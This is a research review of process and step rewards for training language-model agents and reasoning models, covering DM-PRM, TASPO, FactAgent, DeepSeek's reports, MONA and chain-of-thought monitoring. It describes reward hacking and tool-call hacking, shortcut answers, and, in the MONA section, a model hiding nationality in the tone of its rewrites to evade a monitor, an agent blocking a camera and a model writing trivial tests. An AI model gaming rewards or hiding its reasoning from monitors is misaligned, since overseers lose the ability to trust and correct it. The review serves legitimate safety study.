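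| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GRPO + DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO + DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |

The gain over GRPO is much larger than its uncertainty, with a 95% interval of 23 to 35 points in new rooms. The lead over GiGPO is clear only in new rooms. On chores with two objects in familiar rooms, adding DM-PRM to GiGPO lowered success from 81% to 68%. Scoring an ALFWorld run cost less than $20 and took under 2% of the training time.

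Fan and colleagues call the method general-purpose because they didn't train the scorer for either environment, but they wrote a separate question with detailed criteria for each one. Under the ALFWorld question, searching a new place counts as progress, and returning to a searched place without a reason does not. The trained agents explored more and went in circles less, which is the behavior these criteria reward. Fan and colleagues also don't know the contents of Jev's training data, which may have included these benchmarks.

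The log shows whether the attempt succeeded, so the scores could simply reflect the outcome. On ALFWorld, though, the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in scores and the outcome only 7%. The WebShop question ties the scores to the outcome more directly, since the model is told to treat the purchased product and its options as correct if the purchase succeeded.

### When the credit teaches the wrong lesson

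To test whether any step credit would suffice, Fan and colleagues replaced Jev with a simple rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. After 60 updates, the agent trained with this rule solved 11.4% of the tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. It had learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects. These actions have an effect, so they score 1, but they don't advance the task. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large and the cause is visible in the agent's behaviour.

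The decision model's scores also caused a problem on WebShop. Untrained agents usually buy the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average, while searches scored 0.46. Most purchases received negative credit because they were compared with the average for all steps. In a pilot run, the number of purchases in 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 after only three updates, even though an agent can't succeed without buying something. It was reasonable to score most of those purchases low, but comparing them with other kinds of steps taught the agent to buy less. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

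DM-PRM credits each step only for its own score, so an agent gains nothing from prolonging an attempt to collect more scores later. This avoids one of the failures that ruined runs with summed PRM scores. But Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this method of assigning credit is not potential-based shaping and can change the policy that training converges to.

### Redistributing credit from the outcome

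TASPO, introduced in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), limits the influence of step scores more strictly. It multiplies each step's GRPO advantage by a weight between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, for a fixed ε below 1, and the weights average 1 over an attempt. If a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58 and its three steps have weights of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, the steps get advantages of −0.46, −0.52 and −0.75. Because the weights are always positive, the useful steps of a failed attempt are still penalized, but less than the others.

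The weights come from successful attempts at the same task:

1. A separate language model extracts advice from the successes, such as which object the agent must find first.
2. It keeps only the advice that applies to the attempt in question.
3. The policy computes the probability of each action it took, once with the advice in its prompt and once without.
4. Actions that the advice makes more probable than the attempt's other actions get a larger share of positive credit or a smaller share of blame.

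These limits keep the sign and average of each attempt's advantage, but bad advice can still cause training to reinforce the worse action. Suppose one action leads to success 45% of the time and another 55%, and GRPO gives successes +1 and failures −1. If the advice favours the worse action, that action's weight might be 1.3 in successes and 0.7 in failures, so its average credit is 0.45 × 1.3 − 0.55 × 0.7 = +0.20. The better action, weighted 0.7 in successes and 1.3 in failures, gets −0.20. A smaller ε reduces the harm.

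The next table gives success rates for GRPO and TASPO after the same number of updates. The search column shows the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven sets of questions.

| Model | ALFWorld | Search | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.2% → 86.3% | 36.4% → 43.4% | 63.3% → 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% → 90.0% | 48.6% → 49.8% | 75.0% → 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1% → 66.5% | 44.3% → 46.7% | 43.0% → 64.8% |

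TASPO improved every average, but the largest model gained little outside ALFWorld. More than half of the smaller Qwen2.5 model's seven-point gain in search came from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions. The paper also needs some caution because it leaves the value of ε blank and gives two different ALFWorld results, 86.3% and 87.9%, for what appears to be the same experiment. It also lists identical search and shopping scores for the 1.7- and 7-billion-parameter models under OPID, a competing method, which is probably a copying error.

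Yang and colleagues trained a policy to imitate how it behaved when given extra guidance, and it solved only 28.1% of ALFWorld tasks. GRPO alone solved 75.0%, GRPO with this imitation objective added solved 81.7%, and TASPO solved 87.9%. The TASPO result suggests that a signal that works poorly as the sole training objective can still help divide up the credit from a verified outcome.

Like GiGPO, TASPO still gets no training signal from the hardest tasks. If no attempt succeeds, there is no advice to extract and no advantage to redistribute.

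### Estimating which facts helped

Search agents answer questions by looking up documents, and what they find can be compared across attempts even when their queries differ. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, which stores facts from its search results in a running list. After a group of attempts at one question, a program clusters facts that mean the same thing and estimates how much each cluster helped:

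V = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − group's success rate

N is the number of attempts that stored the fact, and S is how many of those succeeded. The added 0.5 and 1 keep small samples from producing extreme estimates.

Suppose half of eight attempts succeed. A fact that appears in four attempts, three of them successful, has a value of 3.5/5 − 0.5 = +0.20. One that appears in three attempts, all failed, has a value of 0.5/4 − 0.5, or about −0.38. A fact that all eight attempts found has a value of 0, even if answering the question requires it, because the estimate measures what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones.

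The values of the stored facts determine a potential, and each step's reward is the change in that potential. A fifth of the reward for a new fact goes to the search that found it, and the rest goes to the step that stored it. Repeating a fact earns nothing, because each cluster of facts counts only once. The paper claims that this preserves the best policy, but the theorem requires subtracting the final potential, which the paper's reward formula does not do.

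When every attempt fails, the success rate is 0, so the formula gives every stored fact a positive value, 0.25 if one attempt found it and 0.06 if all eight did. This rewards agents for storing unusual facts, which may encourage exploration but provides no evidence that those facts are useful.

A 7-billion-parameter FactAgent answered 51.2% of questions exactly right, averaged over seven question sets, compared with 40.5% without the fact rewards. The gap was wider on questions that require several facts, 45.8% to 31.4%. But the version without fact rewards also scored below the 43.2% of Search-R1, an ordinary agent trained on outcomes with the same document collection. Some of the 10.7-point gain may therefore just compensate for the awkward fact list. The best competing agent, ReSearch, reached 48.0% but used Google instead of a fixed collection. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) removes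 such differences in search setup by giving every agent the same retriever, one query per call and at most four turns.

### Tool calls and citations for show

FactAgent receives no reward for a right answer if its fact list is empty. This rule is meant to make the agent rely on evidence, but an agent that already knows the answer could satisfy it by storing any fact. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem called tool-call hacking, in which an agent makes well-formed tool calls and gives right answers, but its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. The agents in that paper were trained with rewards for format and answers, without step scores, so the problem can also occur with outcome rewards.

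Their definition suggests a clear test, changing the search results to see whether the reasoning or the answer changes. They also report a less direct sign, that DeepResearcher, an existing system, concentrated its calls on fewer and fewer tools as they trained it. When they offered the agent an additional, irrelevant tool on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 38.9 to 31.8, so its choice of tools was at least fragile. The concentration alone could be sensible if one tool is the best for most questions.

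Ma and colleagues' remedy rewards the use of evidence. After each search, the agent has to state whether the results were helpful and cite the documents it will use. The total reward averages three parts:

- **Citations.** A step earns +1 if its statement is consistent and the cited documents exist, and −1 otherwise.
- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The training program replaces cited documents with irrelevant text and measures how far the agent's probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent had found nothing helpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
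- **The answer.** Early in training, this part mostly rewards agreement with the cited documents, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Later, it mostly rewards correctness.

The citation reward alone would be easy to exploit, because an agent could cite any document it had retrieved. The sensitivity test makes this harder, but it checks only the agent's verdict on the evidence, not the reasoning that follows. An agent could learn to judge documents accurately and then answer from memory. The inserted passages may also be false, so the test can reward an agent for relying on plausible but false information. And an agent that answers correctly without searching loses the citation reward, which encourages unnecessary searches.

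Even so, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored higher than DeepResearcher with the same tools on all seven question sets, and the irrelevant tool lowered its BioASQ score by only 1.7 points. Part of its lead may come from initial training on examples written by GPT-5, but a model trained only on those examples did much worse. When Ma and colleagues removed the reward for agreement between answers and citations, training became unstable and often collapsed in its later stages.

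### Small worlds and short runs

All of these experiments trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly in simplified environments. ALFWorld has six types of chore. WebShop contains over a million products, but the training code that Fan and colleagues used includes only 1,000. They found that 91% of its test goals also occur in training. When the training and test goals were kept separate, DM-PRM still beat GRPO, 77.0% to 69.2%, in one run each. The search experiments mostly use questions with short, known answers.

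It is unclear whether anyone trained long enough for agents to learn to exploit the better scorers. Success was falling well before update 60 with Fan and colleagues' simple rule. But the main DM-PRM and TASPO runs stopped at 150 updates, and some of Cheng and colleagues' runs in mathematics collapsed much later than that. Fan and colleagues looked for failed attempts with high step scores and found almost none, but they checked only the first 25 updates.

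Longer runs in ALFWorld might not settle the question, because the agent has few ways to mislead the scorer there. It picks from a list of allowed actions, and DM-PRM's log leaves out the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't raise its score with persuasive prose. Agents that write their own search queries, notes and citations have far more control over the scorer's input.

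## What developers of large reasoning models report

Most experiments with step rewards have used policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer and stopped after a few hundred updates. Developers of large reasoning models train policies more than eighty times that size for thousands of updates. Some describe their rewards in technical reports, and those from the Chinese company DeepSeek are unusually detailed. DeepSeek tried step rewards in 2024 and rejected them in 2025 for its first large reasoning model. Later that year it went back to using a learned judge for mathematical proofs.

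### Step rewards in the first version of GRPO

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used a learned reward model to score solutions, whereas most later work checks the final answer. In the outcome version, the reward model gives each solution a single score. In the process version, a PRM scores every step. The training program then normalizes each step score by subtracting the mean of all the step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of these normalized scores from its own step to the end of the solution.

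Suppose a group has two attempts with three steps each, and the second attempt goes wrong at step 2.

| Attempt and step | PRM score | Normalized score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, step 1 | 0.9 | +0.95 | +1.78 |
| First, step 2 | 0.8 | +0.59 | +0.83 |
| First, step 3 | 0.7 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Second, step 1 | 0.9 | +0.95 | −1.78 |
| Second, step 2 | 0.3 | −1.19 | −2.73 |
| Second, step 3 | 0.2 | −1.54 | −1.54 |

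Both opening steps have a PRM score of 0.9, but their advantages have opposite signs because each step also gets credit or blame for the steps after it. Most of the blame still falls on step 2 of the second attempt, where the error occurs. Any extra step that scores above the group's average raises an attempt's total, so this version can reward padding. DeepSeek limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for padding.

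DeepSeek compared the two versions on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Step rewards gave better results on two benchmarks, though the paper shows the difference only as curves. Because both versions used learned scorers, the comparison doesn't show whether step rewards work better than checking the final answer directly. The closest method to an answer check in this experiment repeatedly fine-tunes the policy on its own correct solutions. It did worse than GRPO, but it never penalizes wrong solutions, and that alone could explain the gap.

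In runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek also retrained the reward model on the policy's new solutions, mixed with 10% older data, because the old reward model might not suit the changed policy. This improved accuracy, mostly in the first of two rounds. PRIME later retrained its reward model in every round of training for the same reason.

Reinforcement learning raised the main 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. It made the model's majority votes more accurate but did not increase the share of problems the model solved at least once in several attempts. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with their corrected step scores. *DeepSeekMath* also reports that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong. This figure is informal because it comes from a comment on the dataset's GitHub page, but many PRMs depend on those labels.

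### Why DeepSeek-R1 left PRMs out

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a 671-billion-parameter base model using GRPO for 10,400 updates. The model was rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek deliberately avoided using learned models to score either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks. The paper's section on unsuccessful attempts gives three objections to process reward models.

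One difficulty with process reward models is that general reasoning is hard to divide into steps. The finished R1 model used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 competitions. During R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. A line such as "let me check that equation again" makes no claim, so it is unclear what score it should get.

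DeepSeek also objects that it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale. The weak ProcessBench results for Monte Carlo labels support the concern about automatic labels. Long reasoning makes steps harder to judge, because a policy may abandon a failing approach and start again. A scorer that looks for the first error would reject such a solution even if its final argument is sound.

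The third objection is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more resources and complicates training. The evidence from small models doesn't support "inevitably", since some runs that tied the PRM to checked answers stayed stable. But those runs were short. PRIME's longest comparison lasted 800 updates, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's training, so its stability is weak evidence about a run of that length. Retraining seems manageable by comparison, as PRIME's updates took 28% longer than those of the same method without a scorer.

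*DeepSeek-R1* says that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best answers and can help guide a search. In DeepSeek's experiments, however, PRMs offered only small advantages compared with the extra computation they required during large-scale reinforcement learning. The paper adds that DeepSeek's failures do not prove that the approach cannot work.

The passage gives no numbers to support this verdict, such as the PRM's size, its accuracy or the result of a matching run without it. It also omits how DeepSeek turned the step scores into rewards. This is a serious gap because Liu and colleagues found that step scores could help or hurt depending on the method.

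The DeepSeek-R1 paper documents one case of reward hacking, which involved a reward model that rated helpfulness rather than reasoning steps. The reward kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming problems from Codeforces. DeepSeek still used learned reward models for general requests, which have no answer to check, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage. It applied the helpfulness model only to the summary that follows the reasoning, to limit the model's effect on the reasoning itself.

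R1-Zero shows that a strong model can improve greatly without step rewards. A PRM might still have made training faster or better, but a strong model needs one less because its outcome rewards are less sparse. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per problem, so even if each attempt had only a 15.6% chance of success, all 16 would fail only about 7% of the time.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with a tree search guided by a value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is. The search could improve answers after training, but DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model accurate enough for repeated rounds of search and learning. Kazemnejad and colleagues had also found PPO's value network inaccurate, in experiments on much smaller models.

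### Grading whole proofs

Checking the final answer is useless for proof problems, because the question already states the conclusion and only the argument can be wrong. The proof assistant Lean can't check ordinary mathematical prose, so the reward has to come from people or a learned judge.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model as a verifier. It reads a problem and a proof, writes an analysis of any faults, and gives the whole proof one of three grades:

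- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound logic but small errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

To train it, they collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. If s is the expert's grade and s′ the verifier's, the verifier's reward is

1 − |s′ − s|

provided its answer has the right format.

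A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right grade for an invented reason. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second judge, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and justify the grade. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of analyses, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct grade with a worthless analysis earns nothing.

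On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had just been trained to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier. Some of the gain could come from analyses that score higher without being better, so ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence of quality.

The policy that writes the proofs also has to grade its own work. Its reward is

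R = 0.76 · (verifier's grade) + 0.24 · (accuracy of its own grade) · (quality of its self-analysis)

The table assumes that the self-analysis gets full marks for quality, which is generous when the policy overlooks its own error.

| Verifier's grade | Policy's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy gets more reward for admitting that a proof failed than for denying it, and the most for a correct proof. The self-assessment also produces updates on problems the policy can't solve. If all eight proofs in a group fail and only one is graded honestly, that attempt gets a reward of 0.24 and the other seven get 0. After normalization, its advantage is as large as that of a single correct proof in a group of failures, and the update reinforces the failed proof along with the honest grade.

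Unlike a PRM, the verifier gives the policy only one grade, at the end of the proof, although it examines the steps. It therefore divides credit no more finely than an answer check and gives no extra reward for length. To use the information about where the errors are, Shao and colleagues give the written analysis back to the policy and ask for a revised proof. Mistakes in the analysis can spoil a revision, but they don't directly become rewards for particular steps.

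A policy can still learn to write proofs that fool the verifier, so Shao and colleagues keep retraining it on the policy's newest proofs. They label these proofs by running the verifier many times:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times, and a majority has to confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade.
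4. If no reported fault survives, the proof gets a 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This relies on a reported fault being easier to check than to find, and on repeated attempts finding what a single attempt misses. If each analysis had an independent 20% chance of spotting an error, 64 analyses would all miss it less than once in a million times. But the analyses come from the same model, so running more of them would not catch an error that the model consistently fails to recognize. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement and replaced human labels in the last two rounds of training, but they give no rate of agreement.

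Mathematicians judged that the model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition whose best human score that year was 90. These results required a large search. The model began each problem with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision, and continued for up to 16 rounds.

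Shao and colleagues also found that their model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on single attempts at 91 problems. This is weaker evidence than the expert grades, because their own verifier did the grading and only their model had been trained to score well with it. The expert grades avoid that bias and show that a learned judge can support very strong proof writing. The experiments did not include a policy trained on step scores, so they don't show whether a single grade is a better reward than step scores.

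### Rubrics and teacher models in 2026

Many other tasks have no single right answer either, and developers often grade them with a rubric, a list of criteria that a judging model applies to a response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data preparation of the Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 families of large models. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play data include creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 uses rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which writes out its judgement as GenPRM does.

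Rubrics can be much more informative than a single pass or fail, but criteria like GLM-5's describe a whole response or conversation and don't identify the step in a mathematical argument that caused a failure. The use of such rubrics is evidence that developers again accept learned judges where they have no answer to check, but it is weak evidence about PRMs in mathematics or programming.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes a change that brings back dense feedback without a step scorer. DeepSeek first trains specialist models with GRPO, using different rewards for different fields. Earlier, it followed this with a stage of reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. For V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, a method in which a student model learns from a teacher's reactions to the student's own text. In the usual form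 of the method, the feedback on each token y_t is

log [ π_teacher(y_t | text so far) / π_student(y_t | text so far) ]

Every token gets its own feedback, even in a solution that fails. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the feedback is +0.69. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the feedback is −2.30.

The formula resembles PRIME's token reward, but PRIME's scorer learns to separate right solutions from wrong ones, whereas the teacher only supplies the probability it assigns to the student's next token. Averaged over the student's own solutions, the total feedback is at most 0, and it equals 0 only when the two models assign the same probabilities. The student therefore can't gain by padding its solutions, but it also inherits the teacher's mistakes. The method still requires skilled teachers, and V4's acquire their skill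 through GRPO.

### Large runs with few controls

A controlled test of a PRM at this scale would need at least two runs that differ only in the reward. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours, which *DeepSeek-R1* values at $202,000, and a matching run would cost at least as much. The test could instead use a smaller model. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language, but it cites no comparable experiment in its discussion of PRMs.

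Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, but it did see gains with models of 32 billion parameters and more. Size was not the only factor, because Qwen2-Math-7B later reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Still, a step reward that helps a small policy with problems it almost never solves could be unnecessary for a large policy that solves them regularly.

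Companies also choose what to disclose. DeepSeek's account of its failed attempts is useful even without numbers, because a report on only the final recipe would have left them out. According to the survey of rubric methods, developers often document their use of rubrics only in part. If a technical report does not mention PRMs, the company may have tried them and failed, never tried them, or kept a successful method private.

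## Whether rewarding reasoning makes a model more trustworthy

Most experiments with step rewards measure whether a model gets more answers right. But some researchers argue that step rewards should also make a model safer, because it is rewarded for reasoning that people understand and approve of instead of learning whatever produces good results.

### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made this argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), a post for Ought, which developed the AI research assistant Elicit. They place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers break a task into parts that people can understand, then supervise each part directly. At the other, they train the whole system on its final results.

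One example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. A system could search for studies, check whether each is a randomized trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarize the rest. A person can judge each stage without waiting to see whether the supplements work. Judging the stages matters for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, where results come too late to train on.

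The safety argument against training a system on its results is that a capable enough system may find it easier to raise the measure of those results by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task. If people understand the role of every part, and nobody trains the whole system on its results, there is no overall score to exploit. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction". They are less confident that such systems can compete. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole overtook those with separately designed parts, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to train whole systems in other fields too.

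Lightman and colleagues cite this post when they describe process supervision as "inherently safer". They add that it is more likely to produce reasoning people can follow. Because their PRM chose correct answers more often than their ORM, they claim that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that developers gain performance by choosing the safer method.

They never trained a policy on the scores, so their experiments support only the claim about performance. Stuhlmüller and Byun also had in mind systems that largely do without outcome rewards, whereas training with a PRM usually still rewards correct final answers.

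### Right answers by the wrong method

The safety case for process rewards is stronger if answer checks often reward bad reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling it when the problem calls for a derivation. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage matched, but didn't calculate the percentage for any other salt.

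To detect such shortcuts, they used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and a shortcut counted only if a majority flagged it. No model judged its own work, so in those cases the other two had to agree.

The judges reviewed 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote for competition problems and for questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult test written by experts. They flagged 28.3% of the competition solutions and 37.4% of the HLE solutions, but 2.2% of the solutions to a separate set of easy problems. The table shows five of the eleven models.

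| Model | Answers that were right | Right answers flagged as shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

These percentages are rough. The judges agreed with specialists holding doctorates on 75% of 300 solutions, missing 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms. But with those error rates, the judges would overestimate the share of shortcuts in any set where the true share is below about 30%. A separate correction, using an earlier judge and three of the models, did raise the estimates, for example from 31% to about 37% in mathematics.

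The definition is also debatable, because it depends on which skill a problem is meant to test. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, tested numbers near 200,162 and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a number has only one prime factorization, so checking the product proves the answer is correct. A teacher might object to this solution, but it is not bad reasoning in the sense that matters for safety.

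Another test suggests that the models could not have derived many of the flagged answers. Ren and colleagues told three models to derive their answers or admit that they could not. Under the strictest instructions, the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

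Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on checked answers causes models to take shortcuts, since a guess sometimes earns a reward and giving up never does. They explicitly don't claim to have shown this, and some of their results don't fit a simple version of the conjecture. In the GPT and Gemini families, newer versions took fewer shortcuts than older ones, although developers have presumably been using more of this training. The Claude Opus models also improved until version 4.8, which took more shortcuts than version 4.7.

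Even if answer checks cause models to take shortcuts, ordinary step scores may not prevent it, because a shortcut such as a numerical search can contain no wrong steps. Ren and colleagues ran a step checker like those in ProcessBench on 226 solutions with right answers, about half of them shortcuts. It found a fault in 85% of the shortcuts but also in 53% of the legitimate solutions. (They put its precision at about 42%, but these rates imply about 60%.) A policy trained on its judgments would often lose reward for legitimate work. Rewarding only fully correct reasoning did make reasoning more faithful in the study of synthetic problems, but that study had a program that could check every step exactly.

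### Stopping later rewards from flowing back

"Process supervision" can refer to two training methods with different incentives. In the usual method, each step gets its own score plus credit for later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) points out that this teaches a policy to follow a process that both looks good and leads to a high final reward. Training therefore still reinforces an early step that makes a later reward easier to obtain by improper means.

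Their alternative is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ignoring discounts and baselines, the multiplier Ψ for step t is

- ordinary training: Ψₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T
- MONA: Ψₜ = rₜ + approvalₜ

Although the optimization is myopic, meaning it ignores later rewards, the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The policy can learn a long plan only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer at the time.

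This is a truncated return, so errors in the approval can change what the policy learns. MONA truncates the return anyway, to stop the policy from learning plans that the overseer doesn't understand. If the overseer could predict the results of optimal play exactly, truncation wouldn't make the policy worse. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each point, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the ideal MONA policy does at least as well as the expert.

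The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. This rules out Monte Carlo labels, and Farquhar and colleagues cite the Math-Shepherd paper as an example of the methods they exclude. A PRM trained on such labels predicts success by any means, including improper ones, so cutting off later rewards would not be enough to make training with it safe.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments that they designed to allow hacks that take several steps. Both methods received the same step rewards.

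A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. For example, one problem asks whether a triangle has two equal sides. If all ten tests use such triangles and expect "True", every test is correct, but a program that always returns "True" passes them all.

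The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose the model's program passes 60% of a varied set of tests and 100% of a trivial set, and every test in both sets is correct. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for the varied set and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 for the trivial one. MONA credits it with 0.1 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests instead of varied ones. In the experiment, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse programs, as judged by separate high-quality tests.

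In the loan-review experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it rarely triggered the monitor because it hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described the loan as small compared with a Welsh teacher's income, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little money to spare. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

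In a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw a block go in. An agent trained to plan far ahead used one block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both blocks into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one block, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but some planning horizons still produced good performance without the hack.

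In another test on the loan task, the hidden signals returned when the overseer's approval was replaced with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. This supports the rule that approval should not depend on observed results, even when the policy doesn't control the later steps.

### What MONA costs

MONA prevents only hacks that need several steps. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected output. A model can also win approval by persuading the overseer that a bad step is good. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the overseer then has more of them to judge.

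The tests don't show how much useful ability a developer would give up by using MONA. The reward that MONA lost in them came mostly from hacks, so losing it was an improvement. In ordinary work, a policy may also discover a good plan whose early steps look pointless. Farquhar and colleagues say, for example, that MONA would probably not have learned AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, a move that expert Go players first took for a mistake. In mathematics, MONA would not reward an odd substitution for making a hard problem solvable unless the overseer saw its value in advance.

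For this reason they don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most hacks. Their evidence is also narrow. Both language-model tests had only two steps, and in the programming test they told the model to write bad programs at first so that training could improve it. In a fourth environment, two agents bid in auctions, but neither method led to stable collusion, so the experiment could not show a benefit from MONA.

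### The reasoning as a record

Another objection is that PRMs, even when they judge steps accurately, could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers check it for signs of misbehavior, usually with the help of another model. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone, but researchers worry that changes in training could make it less reliable. When training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model can learn to leave them out of its reasoning and act on them anyway.

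In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that covers only reinforcement learning. The guidelines recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026). The graders should still penalize attempts to exploit the training environment, so the model loses reward for its actions rather than its reasoning. Monitors can read the reasoning as long as their verdicts don't become rewards.

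This separation has been hard to maintain. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reports that graders had seen some chains of thought during the training of models that OpenAI later released. OpenAI corrected the errors and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis. This is mildly reassuring about small amounts of grading, but a PRM would grade the reasoning in every update.

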